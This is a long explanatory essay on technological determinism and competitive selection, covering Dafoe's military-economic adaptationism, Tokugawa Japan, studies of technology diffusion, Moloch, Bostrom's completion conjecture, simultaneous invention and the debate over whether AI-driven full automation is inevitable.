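The second premise is open to challenge. Slave economies depended on enslaved people's work and treated them appallingly, so needing people's work is not enough to make a system serve them. Nor is it always necessary, since rich countries spend heavily on pensioners who no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have done abhorrent things while relying on human labour, but argue that those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. They could also point out that pensioners can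 vote, and that most workers expect to become pensioners. The treatment of pensioners is therefore weak evidence of how people would be treated if hardly anyone's work were needed.

Some critics of Critch's production web make an objection that also applies here: if every AI system faithfully served its owners, the owners would still receive the profits, and an AI manager would warn its board long before the company used up the air. They add that supporting humanity would take only a tiny share of a very rich economy's output, so a company that paid its part would hardly fall behind. One reply is that boards would stop consulting their AI managers so often because the meetings slowed them down, even if every board wished that the others would stop too. Small delays might matter a great deal while companies were competing for control of the new economy. Even if the objection is right, people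 who own no shares would benefit little unless governments taxed the profits and distributed them.

Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing ordinary workers. Several are autocracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but its government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army.

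## How competition decides which technologies spread

In Critch's stories about the production web, companies automate because their rivals will overtake them if they don't. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, applies similar reasoning to whole societies over centuries. He calls his theory, which dates from 2015, military–economic adaptationism. The argument runs roughly like this:

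1. Some technologies give the societies that use them a military or economic advantage.
2. Where there are many independent societies, at least one will sooner or later adopt such a technology.
3. The adopters can then take resources from the others or coerce them, unless the others adopt it too.
4. So over long periods, fewer and fewer ways of life can survive without the technology, even though each society could refuse it for a time.

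Suppose ten kingdoms share a plain, and a new plough doubles the harvest but only works if the peasants give up their common fields. Nine kings value the commons and forbid the plough. The tenth allows it, and within a generation he can feed twice as many soldiers. The other nine can copy him, pay him tribute or fight a larger army. They can still forbid the plough, but the consequences get worse every year. A kingdom on an island two hundred miles away could refuse for much longer.

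This is competitive selection, and it gives a reason to believe the insensitivity and restraint claims without believing the goal claim. Nobody wanted a plain without commons, including the tenth king, who wanted a bigger harvest. The argument applies only to technologies that bring an advantage, so the kingdoms' music and marriage customs can vary freely as long as they don't affect the harvest or the army.

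Dafoe restated the theory in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Opponents of determinism had said that technology only opens a door and doesn't make anyone walk through it. Dafoe agreed that technology opens the door, but said that military and economic competition "forces us through".

Most people never feel the force of military competition, because wars are rare and most governments are not expecting an invasion this year. Dafoe argues that it can still shape governments' decisions through vicarious selection, in which a test takes the place of real failure. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building plane after plane and watching them crash. A government can likewise imagine losing a war and reform in advance. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a government that adopts a technology out of admiration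 or greed may look the same from outside as one that adopts it out of fear.

### What "determinism" can mean

Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology develops by its own logic, shapes society more than society shapes it, or both. Many scholars use the term only for views they reject. Dafoe recalls that the department where he began his doctorate treated determinism as a view that nobody serious held. He thinks the label covers several claims that should be treated separately.

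| Claim | What it says | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technological politics | People build political aims into things, which then shape how others behave | Straight boulevards in Paris helped cavalry reach riots |
| Technological momentum | Past investment makes a system hard to leave | Spread-out American cities depend on cars |
| Unintended consequences | Effects that nobody foresaw push societies one way or another | Snowmobiles among the Skolt Sámi |
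| Autonomous technology | Technique follows its own laws, and people serve it | Ellul's *la technique* |
| Military–economic adaptationism | Competition wears down societies that refuse advantageous technologies | Japan after 1853 |

Someone can accept the first three claims and still think that history could have taken almost any course. Momentum, for instance, only keeps a society on the path it happened to take. Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate even this effect, because the path taken was often the cheapest available and would probably have won without momentum.

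Social constructivists, who oppose the determinists, study how particular people shaped particular machines. They found rival designs and dead ends, and concluded that the bicycle could have looked different. Dafoe thinks both groups can be right, at different scales. He notes that scholars who look closely at daily decisions tend to conclude that individuals and ideas matter most, while those who compare centuries tend to find patterns that no individual controls.

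He compares this to the study of water. One group of scientists shows that wind makes ripples, and another shows that thrown rocks make waves. Then someone who has travelled the world reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss this because they have never seen the Moon touch the sea. But the observer still owes them a mechanism, and Dafoe offers competition as the mechanism for the long trends in history. (The analogy flatters macrohistory a little, since a tide table gives the hour of high water and no historian can do anything comparable.)

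The theory depends mainly on scale, but it also requires that societies be in contact and that competition be strong enough to matter. Dafoe says that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, although fear of losing ground to an adversary still drives governments to act. He also places environmental selection above military and economic selection, because a society can win its wars and then exhaust the land that feeds it.

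One of Dafoe's examples, from the historian Thomas Hughes, is British electricity. Britain had many small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local self-government, but they became too expensive and the country moved to a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War. But Parliament had created the board that built the grid in 1926, before the war, so cost seems to have mattered more than the threat of invasion.

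### Japan gives up guns and takes up steam

Dafoe chose Japan as a case of a society deliberately going against what competition favoured. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in the 1540s. The country's lords were at war with each other, and by the end of the century almost all of them had armed their soldiers with guns. Then the Tokugawa family defeated its rivals and founded the shogunate, a government that kept the peace for over two hundred years.

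After the wars ended, the shogunate cut the supply of guns. In 1607 it required the makers of guns and powder to move to the town of Nagahama and get official approval for each order, according to the blogger lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. Dafoe adds that the shogunate paid gunsmiths a stipend not to make guns. Japan's weapons fell far behind Europe's, but people kept firearms as farm tools, heirlooms and symbols of power, so Dafoe's claim that Japan eventually lost the technology is too strong.

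In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived in Japan with orders to open the country to trade. His steamships moved against the wind without sails, and he demonstrated the power of his cannon to the Japanese. He said he would return the following year to finish the negotiations. Dafoe relates that when the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, Perry said he would bring more.

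Fifteen years of upheaval followed. *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (Howell, 2024) notes that the fall of the shogunate brought Japan's first large-scale fighting in two centuries, and denies that it was merely a result of the political crisis. In 1868 the winners restored the emperor to power in the Meiji Restoration. The new government sent people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia in a major war.

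This fits the theory well. While the lords were fighting, none of them could safely give up guns. After one family defeated the rest, it could restrict guns across the whole country, and the sea kept foreign rivals away. Once steamships weakened that barrier, the old way of life lasted only fifteen more years. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, said that a country on the steppes of Asia would never have had so much freedom.

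Still, giving up guns was probably not what left Japan vulnerable to Perry. China had never abandoned gunpowder, yet Britain beat it easily in the First Opium War of 1839–42. Perry's advantage came from an industrial economy that could build steam engines and heavy guns in quantity. According to Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* (2023), the deepest military effects of technology arguably come from general-purpose technologies like steam power, electricity and the computer, more than from particular weapons. If so, a society that wants to stay competitive can hardly refuse the steam engine, even if it may be able to refuse a particular weapon.

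Japan could have responded differently to Perry's ships. China was under similar pressure and reformed far more slowly, and Japanese factions fought a war over the right response. Dafoe says that few cases are as clear as Japan's, because societies usually absorb the pressure gradually and also imitate neighbours they admire. Japan's case shows that selection can work this way, but we can't tell from it how often this happens.

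The blogger finds the case interesting for nuclear disarmament because Tokugawa Japan was almost a closed system, so disarming its warring houses was a little like disarming all the world's powers. Outsiders ended Japan's arrangement, but a world that agreed to disarm would have no outsiders, so the comparison is more hopeful than that ending suggests.

### Two centuries of railways, telephones and tractors

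If competition pushes societies to adopt technology, they should adopt it faster when competition is stronger. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested this with data on twenty important technologies in more than 150 countries from 1820 to 2008.

Most countries import nearly all their technology. In 1995 the seven largest industrialised countries did about 84% of the world's research and development. Whether a new technology spreads to other countries depends largely on whether their governments let it in, and people who stand to lose from it usually lobby to keep it out. Milner and Solstad argue that governments resist this lobbying when they are worried about other states.

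Their model links that worry to the distribution of power, because a government gains more from keeping up when power is spread more evenly. Suppose a country might end up in a dispute with any of twenty others. If most of them are about as strong as it is, even a small improvement, such as a few more railways, could decide several disputes. The same railways would rarely change who would win if a few of those countries were very powerful and the rest very weak.

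To measure how evenly power is spread, Milner and Solstad use each state's average share of six resources: total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. They combine the shares into a concentration score:

C = √[(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here s is a state's share and n is the number of states. The score is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. If one of four states has 70% of the resources and the others have 10% each, the score is 0.6. In the real world it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

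Adoption is measured as the yearly growth in the amount of each technology per person, such as kilometres of railway or the number of telephones. A technology is no longer counted once its leading user starts to abandon it, so that a country doesn't appear to be falling behind when it sends fewer telegrams after getting telephones.

When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected growth in technology per person rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. The faster rate shortens the time a country takes to double its telephones per person from about sixteen and a half years to about twelve and a half. This difference in growth was larger than that associated with a similar shift in civil war, interstate war or the type of political regime. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but changes in adoption did not help predict later concentration.

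Milner and Solstad guessed that two of the twenty technologies, televisions and cash machines, would be of little use against a foreign rival. When they left these out, the association became about 20% stronger. Dafoe's theory would predict this, though two technologies are not many.

The main analysis uses more than 80,000 observations but only 188 years of concentration scores, because every country has the same score in a given year. The score moved in a few long swings, and anything else that changed over the same decades could have affected adoption. Milner and Solstad ran many checks, such as removing energy and steel from the score because these partly measure technology, and the results held up. They acknowledge, though, that causes are always difficult to untangle at this scale. Their main model explains only about 9% of the variation in how fast a given technology spread in a given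 country and year, so local decisions could also have mattered a lot.

The history of Sweden's railways supplements the statistics. For more than a quarter of a century, the Swedish parliament debated and rejected proposals to pay for railways. Private attempts also failed, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and the next session of parliament was preoccupied with foreign affairs. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Parliament soon agreed to fund the railways, and by the early 1870s they were taking almost 15% of government revenue.

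The military use of railways had been known for some time, so no new discovery explains the change of policy. Nobody had attacked Sweden either, which makes this a good example of a government responding to an imagined threat. But politicians who wanted railways for trade would also have found the war a convenient argument. Dafoe would accept both an explanation based on individuals persuading one another in the debates and one based on the concentration score, which fell in the years before the vote.

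All this evidence concerns the speed of adoption. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and when people invented the twenty technologies, and they did not investigate whether countries that were slow to adopt them disappeared.

### Weapons from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution

A longer record comes from Seshat, a databank of past societies. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used it to study 373 societies that occupied 35 small regions around the world over almost 10,000 years. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each society had, including kinds of armour and fortification, and combined the results into a single score. They tested which conditions in one century predicted the score in the next.

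One theory they tested concerns the number of inventors. If N is the world's population and T is the current level of technology, then technology grows at the rate

dT/dt = kNT

where k is a constant. More people means more potential inventors, and a larger stock of inventions gives each of them more to build on. If both N and T double, technology grows four times as fast.

World population, the spread of iron and cavalry, and closeness to the Silk Roads (the trade routes that linked eastern and western Eurasia) predicted later military technology. Together with the productivity of farming, these factors accounted for about 72% of the variation in the military technology score. Regions also tended to have weapons like those of societies with related languages.

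Among societies in the same position, size and sophistication of government had no detectable effect on how likely a society was to improve its weapons. This supports the idea that the course of military technology depends little on any one society, and it is probably the best evidence of its kind.

The evidence that competition was the cause is weaker. Turchin and colleagues argue that once a weapon had proved itself, neighbouring societies had to adopt it or be left behind. But they did not measure competition directly. They inferred it partly from the spread of iron and cavalry, which may also have spread through trade, since the Silk Roads carried merchants and craftsmen as well as armies. Their data also cannot yet show how often people in a region adopted new weapons themselves and how often conquerors brought them.

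Some researchers think that war has shaped whole societies too. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and quantitative approaches to history, lists work by Turchin and others that treats warfare as the driver of hierarchical societies and very large empires. Six of the eight quantitative studies the review found on social complexity use the Seshat databank, so a mistake in how Seshat records early states could affect most of them.

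According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, societies have become more complex more often than they have become simpler, as if something were pushing them in that direction. But many became simpler, and some went through several cycles of expansion and collapse. Turchin and colleagues likewise found periods in which regions lost military technologies.

### Which kinds of state win

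Dafoe, with MacInnes and Garfinkel, argues that competition selects not only tools but also forms of state, including some that are worse for the people who live in them. Farming shows how a way of life can spread while making people worse off. Dafoe cites evidence that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution. But farming feeds far more people than hunting on the same land, so farmers could outnumber neighboring hunters even if they were shorter and sicker.

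The sovereign state may have spread in a similar way. In medieval Europe it had rivals, such as city-states and the Hanseatic League, a network of trading towns. Spruyt (1994) argues in *Institutional selection in international relations* that sovereign states had a competitive advantage because they rationalised their economies, for example by standardising weights and measures, and this went with a greater capacity to wage war. Common weights would have helped merchants even in peacetime, so competition here favoured something that was also useful to ordinary people.

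Competition favours different kinds of state in different conditions. *War, Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* distinguishes low-density systems, where competition creates larger but more decentralised empires, from high-density systems, where it creates larger and more centralised states. Competition speeds up centralisation only where rulers already have reasons to govern directly. A forecast that competition will produce a particular kind of government therefore has to specify the conditions.

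Historians have a similar argument about gunpowder. *Guns and Government* (2017) describes a debate between determinists, who see firearms as the main cause of change in Europe and Japan, and critics, who prefer explanations with many causes. The determinists have persuaded more of the public, partly because their account is simple and clear. The critics are less persuasive because they have never agreed on an alternative, though they could still be right.

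### Weak states, imitation and hindsight

Selection between states seems weak, because hardly any states disappear and many weak ones survive. Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868 and still exists, with about forty thousand people and two much larger neighbours. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, and many of the newer ones could not defend themselves against a determined attack.

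Dafoe can reply that selection acts on practices even when it does not eliminate states. Liechtenstein has no tanks, but it has electricity, computers and a modern banking system. Milner and Solstad also found that their result held when they looked only at minor powers. This is a good defence of the claim that advantageous technologies spread, but it gives up much of the role that the original theory assigned to military threats. Liechtenstein installed telephones because its people wanted them and its firms had to sell to customers who used them, not because it feared Switzerland.

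Imitation is therefore a serious rival explanation. Poorer societies often copy the dress, schools and machines of richer ones. Richer societies are usually stronger too, so copying out of admiration or fear tends to spread the same things. Items that bring prestige but no competitive advantage can help distinguish the two explanations. If governments under threat hurry to build power stations but show no special interest in opera houses, competition is probably at work. The result for televisions and cash machines is limited evidence of this kind.

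The reasoning also becomes circular if we call a technology advantageous because it spread, since "advantageous technologies spread" can then never be false. To avoid this, we have to identify the advantage independently of whether the technology spread. For example, it took only weeks to train a musketeer but years to train an archer, and a general could have known that before any battle. Someone who judged weapons by their rate of fire would have wrongly expected the bow to prevail, because a skilled archer could shoot much faster than a musketeer. Unless researchers name the relevant advantage beforehand, they are not making a prediction, only giving an explanation afterwards that may or may not be true.

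Even strong selection may leave many options open. Democracies and dictatorships both fought the Second World War with tanks, radar and aircraft. Milner and Solstad cite the finding that countries have reached the technological frontier through very different policies. Competition may require a country to have electricity but let it decide who owns the power stations and how much the workers earn.

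### "Meditations on Moloch"

The best-known popular version of the argument is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for a monstrous industrial civilisation in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Alexander uses the name for competition that nobody can stop. He argues that when people compete for one thing, anyone who sacrifices another value to get more of that thing will pull ahead. The rest must make the same sacrifice or lose, and this continues until they have given up every value they can trade away.

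He illustrates this with rats on an island. At first there is plenty of food, and the rats have time to make art. They multiply until the island is full. Then some rats give up art and spend all their time looking for food, and their descendants gradually replace the artists.

Competition has not destroyed every other value so far. Countries that compete hard still pay for orchestras, national parks and the care of people who will never work again. Some values even help countries compete. Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster as they became more democratic, so over the two centuries they studied, governments did not have to choose between democracy and keeping up. Literacy and public health improve people's lives and also make them better soldiers and workers.

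Alexander recognizes that the process has limits. Resources may be plentiful, physical facts may make some sacrifices useless, firms and politicians may have to compete by giving people what they value, and people may agree to hold back. He worries that technology will weaken most of these limits. The past can't refute this prediction, but it depends on how large an advantage each sacrifice brings.

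Suppose one country supports the arts and grows by 2% a year. Its rival stops funding the arts, invests the money instead and grows by 2.1%. After a century, the rival's economy is only about 10% larger than it would have been, and it takes about seven hundred years to pull ahead by a factor of two. Over that time there will be plagues, revolutions and changes of policy, any of which could matter more than the arts budget. But if some sacrifice let the rival grow by 12% a year, it would pull ahead by the same factor in just over seven years, and the first country would have very little time to negotiate.

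## Whether the course of technology is fixed in advance

Competition can spread a plough only after somebody has invented one. When people call a technology inevitable, they often mean that the invention itself was bound to come, and this can mean four different things. For the telephone, they are:

1. Somebody was going to invent it sooner or later.
2. It was going to appear around the 1870s.
3. It was going to come after the telegraph and before radio.
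4. People were going to use it for private conversation.

Someone could be certain of the first claim and have no opinion about the rest. Even the fourth is less obvious than it looks. From 1893, a company in Budapest used telephone lines to read the news and relay operas to subscribers, much as radio stations did later.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom gives the first claim its most careful form, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. He conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. A technology is possible in this sense if physical laws and material constraints allow it.

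The prediction is about capabilities, such as talking to someone a thousand miles away, so it could come true in a world with radios and no telephones. Bostrom accepts that funding one line of research instead of another brings some capabilities sooner. But he thinks the neglected ones will still be developed, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding eventually make the direct route take only a tiny effort.

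He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too hard for people ever to develop. Or some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. A permanent worldwide ban on one dangerous machine could cause this. Citing the conjecture as proof that such a ban must fail would therefore be circular, because the conjecture already assumes that no such ban lasts.

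The conjecture doesn't specify when or in what order people will develop capabilities, or whether and how they will use them. Bostrom thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and culture, on individual choices and on chance. No finite stretch of history could refute the conjecture, because it has no deadline and a capability still missing in the year 3000 could arrive later.

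Bostrom's definition of technology covers institutions, so the conjecture also implies that people will eventually find a reliable way to stop dangerous projects, if one is possible and counts as an important basic capability. People who talk about inevitability rarely mention this implication.

### Inventors who arrive together

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each took a design for a telephone to the United States patent office. Bell got the patent. According to (Roughly) Daily, the dispute between Bell's company and Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's invention, cost millions of dollars before it ended in Bell's favour in 1879.

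If Bell had died in childhood, Americans would probably still have had the telephone in the 1870s. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases in which several people independently made the same invention at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 cases and noted that several people had independently discovered this pattern.

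Merton went further and argued that such multiple discoveries are the norm, and that discoveries made only once need explaining. According to the historian Brooke, part of Merton's evidence was how much scientists worry about being first, which they would hardly do if they didn't expect somebody else to make the same discovery. Merton inferred that when a discovery has only one discoverer, it is usually because that person published before others working toward it could finish.

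The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton heard a similar argument as a graduate student at Harvard. A sociology professor told him that multiples showed that creativity was the product of a social and cultural system, which left psychologists nothing to study. In *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* (Simonton, 2018), he replies that multiples cannot be evidence for this kind of determinism. He has also developed a model in which they arise by chance.

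Suppose a hundred people are each trying to make a certain invention, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding this decade. On average one of them will succeed, but sometimes nobody does and sometimes several do. When many people each have a small, independent chance, the number of successes follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is m, the probability of exactly k successes is

P(k) = mᵏe⁻ᵐ / k!

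With an average of one success, the results for 1,000 possible inventions are roughly these:

| Successful inventors | Possible inventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 37% |
| One | 368 | 37% |
| Two or more | 264 | 26% |

A historian would find only the 632 inventions that somebody made. About 42% of them would be multiples, which would look like strong evidence that inventions come when the conditions for them are right. But people would have missed more than a third of the possible inventions.

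The historian also could not work out how many possible inventions had been missed, because they would find the same 632 even if there were another thousand that nobody ever thought of trying. A list of multiples, however long, leaves out the cases that would count against inevitability.

The model fits Bostrom's conjecture better than it fits the claim about dates. If a hundred people keep trying with the same odds, they find about 63% of the remaining inventions each decade, and after fifty years fewer than 1% are left. So an invention can be uncertain in any given decade but nearly certain in the long run. This assumes that people keep trying and that their chances are independent. But Bell and Gray both built on the telegraph, so whatever helped or hindered one probably affected the other.

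Technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) goes further in *Convergence*, suggesting that if history could start again, much the same inventions might appear in much the same order. He cites Simonton's own analysis of the 1922 list as evidence that inventors are interchangeable. But inventors could be interchangeable without any particular invention being inevitable, just as any player can win a lottery that has no winner some weeks.

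### How often people have the same idea

To measure how common multiples are, researchers need a field where they can count nearly all the ideas, including the minor ones. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several attempts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biology allows a better count, because researchers submit almost every protein structure they work out to a single databank, usually before they publish. Using the databank, Hill and Stein found that for 2.9% of proteins, separate teams had independently worked on closely related proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first amounted to about 0.02% of successful American patent applications.

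These rates are far below the 42% in the example. Under the same chance model, the protein figure implies that scientists missed about sixteen possible discoveries for every one they made in that period. But that calculation wrongly treats every protein as equally attractive. Hill and Stein found that the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group, and that scientists could largely tell beforehand which proteins would matter.

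Clancy works out what this means for someone who drops an idea. If the chance that another person publishes it is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% to 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

The chance that someone publishes an important idea in a given year might be 10%. The chance that nobody publishes it in twenty years is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Wars have provided a rough test by cutting scientists off from one another. After 1914, researchers on the two sides of the First World War largely lost access to each other's journals, and the topics of their papers grew less similar every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the mathematician Persi Diaconis struggled for twenty years with a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve. When the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that mathematicians there had worked extensively on such problems.

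Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is robust but the branches and twigs are not. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley) similarly finds that two or more teams arrived at almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. People can see that a light bulb would be useful, so many try to make one. Discoveries are fragile when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Lemley says that the exceptions, which had a single inventor, often came from an accident or an error in an experiment. Without those accidents and errors, the inventions might have taken a very long time to appear.

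### "The future of AI is already written"

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, used simultaneous invention to support a much stronger conclusion. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, reject the picture of humanity as a ship's captain choosing a course. They compare it to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but these only delay the water. Their argument is roughly this:

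1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, in a tree of dependencies that nobody designed.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly, and societies with similar problems arrive at similar solutions.
3. People can forgo a technology that has good substitutes or pays off slowly, but not one that brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
4. AI that replaces workers entirely will bring such advantages, and AI that only assists them will not keep up.
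5. So full automation is inevitable, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it.

The first premise is true, and it fixes part of the order. Nobody could make a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. But many inventions don't depend on each other, and the tree doesn't fix their order.

For the second premise, Barnett and colleagues cite Bell and Gray, whose filings were the fifth and thirty-ninth that the patent office recorded on the same day. They also point out that OpenAI trained its AI model GPT-4 in 2022, after the necessary computing power became available in about 2020. Their other evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for over ten thousand years. Yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, a hereditary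 nobility and officials who collected taxes.

These similarities are better evidence than the case of Bell and Gray, who lived in the same country and worked with the same equipment. They suggest that large farming societies tend to develop cities and states. They are weaker evidence about particular machines, because a list of similarities doesn't show how many differences there were. The Aztecs, for example, had no iron tools or ocean-going ships. There are also few independent cases. Barnett and colleagues mention Egypt and Mesopotamia separately, but the two were close enough to trade.

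Sandberg considers the claim that all mature civilisations end up behaving alike a bold one, and thinks historical evidence goes against it. He adds that societies have more room to differ as technology relaxes material limits. For example, a farmer in a dry valley has few ways to water a field, while a rich country can use cheap electricity for many things.

The fourth premise rests on a comparison between two ways of cleaning rooms. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in each room, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once by themselves. This is a good reason to expect that companies will want full automation wherever it works, but it doesn't show when full automation will arrive, who will own the robots or what the cleaners will live on.

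### Wheels without carts

Luke Drago, co-founder of a company that builds AI for individual users, calls the view that technology's course is fixed in advance "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already settled who is saved. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. A common explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the llamas' backs. The Maya also built an almost straight road more than sixty miles long.

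The example supports Barnett and colleagues on one point, because people invented the wheel on both sides of the Atlantic, but it is just as good evidence against the idea that invention leads to use. Drago gives other cases in which useful knowledge arrived early or disappeared. The ancient Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

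A determinist could answer that carts, gears and durable concrete all arrived eventually. Drago objects that nothing could refute a claim with no time limit. He makes the same objection to the third premise, because its defenders can dismiss any technology that people have held back as not decisive. The remedy, as with theories of competition, is to name the decisive technologies in advance, and Barnett and colleagues have done so for AI.

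Drago's main proposal is to change the order of inventions, which he calls differential technological development. People could, for instance, invent bigger shields before bigger arrows. His best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it before it could compete with coal, and it became cheaper as manufacturers produced more of it. Physics may have guaranteed that cheap solar panels were possible, but people had to buy expensive ones first, and waiting to do so prolonged the burning of coal.

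Drago wants people to do something similar with AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. He thinks they need to start early, because ordinary people can pay for such tools only while they still have wages, which automation may take away. It is uncertain whether these tools could compete with full automation for long, and Drago admits he cannot guarantee it.

The Mechanize essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job. Drago thinks this undermines the essay's claim that full automation is inevitable, since an inevitable future should need no recruits. That objection goes too far, because someone can believe that full automation will arrive whatever happens and still want it to arrive sooner. But if new engineers can bring it forward, then its date depends on what people choose.

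### Different routes to the same place

In a reply titled *Water Above the Ocean*, the blogger keller accepts more of the determinist case, agreeing that a society's economy does much to shape the rest of it and that growing rice, for example, takes more cooperation than growing wheat. But keller points out that not all water runs straight to the sea. Some stays in lakes and glaciers for thousands of years, and similarly, the Amish still farm with horses.

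keller then compares countries that left the British Empire. Britain was too small to govern so much territory forever, so in some sense the independence of the United States, Canada, Australia and India was inevitable. The United States broke away quickly, while power passed to Canada and Australia slowly and peacefully. In India, independence came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A British official in 1946 who reasoned that India would be independent anyway would have been right, and would have learned nothing about what to do.

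Where a society ends up depends on the route it took, which economists call path dependence. India, for instance, still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. keller argues that faster progress in AI gives people less time to plan and adapt, but also wants some technologies to come sooner, such as self-driving cars that could save millions of lives.

Another blogger, senyakk, concedes even more in *human agency at stake*. Senyakk thinks that, barring a catastrophe, full automation is coming and nobody can choose otherwise, but that people can still decide who owns the machines and who benefits. This position accepts the first of the four claims and rejects the fourth. It also makes politics very important, because the machines' owners will have some say in how society shares what the machines produce.

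### Why history is neither fixed nor shapeless

Sandberg's argument against historical laws, which he takes from Popper, helps explain how the determinists and their critics can both have good examples. Some small events cancel out, as in a gas, and others grow until they change the whole system. Both happen in earthquakes. The numbers of large and small earthquakes follow a very regular pattern, yet the date and strength of any one earthquake depend on tiny events in the rock.

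With railways, too, the people who built the first ones hardly affected whether the technology would arrive, but they did affect the width of the track for two centuries. Many people in Britain were working on steam locomotives in the early nineteenth century, so railways would have come without George Stephenson. But Stephenson set the rails of his main lines about four feet eight and a half inches apart, close to the spacing on the colliery tracks he knew. Other engineers had to match that spacing if they wanted their trains to run on his lines, and more than half the world's railways still use it, though Isambard Kingdom Brunel's wider track may well have been better.

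Sandberg thinks people are harder to predict than rocks because they create lasting structures that change what happens next. His examples are the World Wide Web and the rules about who can order a nuclear strike, institutions that seem to have begun with individuals or small groups. An error in such nuclear rules could matter more than any number of inventions.

Popper's point about the unpredictability of ideas counts strongly against forecasts of how and when people will solve a problem, but less against forecasts that something is possible. Bostrom describes what the engineer Eric Drexler named "theoretical applied science", the use of known physical laws and computer simulation to study machines nobody can build yet. Someone who knew Newton's laws could have calculated the speed needed to reach the Moon centuries before anybody had a rocket that could get there, but they could not have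 predicted from this calculation that the United States would go in 1969 to beat the Soviet Union.

### "It will happen anyway"

Even if full automation, or some other technology, is certain to arrive, it doesn't follow that a person's choice to work on it makes no difference. Many people make this inference, but a simple example shows why it fails.

A city heats its homes with electricity, which is expensive but harms nobody. In year 10 engineers will invent a cheap fuel, and the whole city will switch to it. Its smoke will kill 1,000 people a year until year 15, when other engineers will invent a filter that makes the smoke harmless.

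| What people change | Fuel arrives | Filter arrives | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5,000 |
| Delay the fuel by two years | Year 12 | Year 15 | 3,000 |
| Hurry the filter by two years | Year 10 | Year 13 | 3,000 |
| Invent the filter first | Year 10 | Year 9 | 0 |

By year 20, the city has the same fuel and filter in every case. Both inventions were inevitable, but up to 5,000 lives depended on their timing and order.

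The example also shows when a delay is useless or harmful. If engineers start work on the filter only after people begin to die, the gap will be five years whenever the fuel arrives, so the delay only moves the 5,000 deaths to later years. Or suppose the city now burns coal that kills 1,500 people a year. Delaying the cleaner fuel by two years would then cause 1,000 extra deaths. So someone who wants to slow a technology down has to show that people will use the time well and that the technology isn't replacing something more harmful.

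How much one developer matters depends on who would take its place. Suppose inventing the fuel would take one laboratory a hundred years, so ten equal laboratories sharing the work would finish in ten. If one withdrew, the other nine would need about 11.1 years. That thirteen-month delay would save about 1,100 lives, as long as the filter still arrived in year 15. But if the laboratory's staff and funders moved to the other nine, there might be no delay. The delay would also be shorter if the laboratories had been duplicating each other's work.

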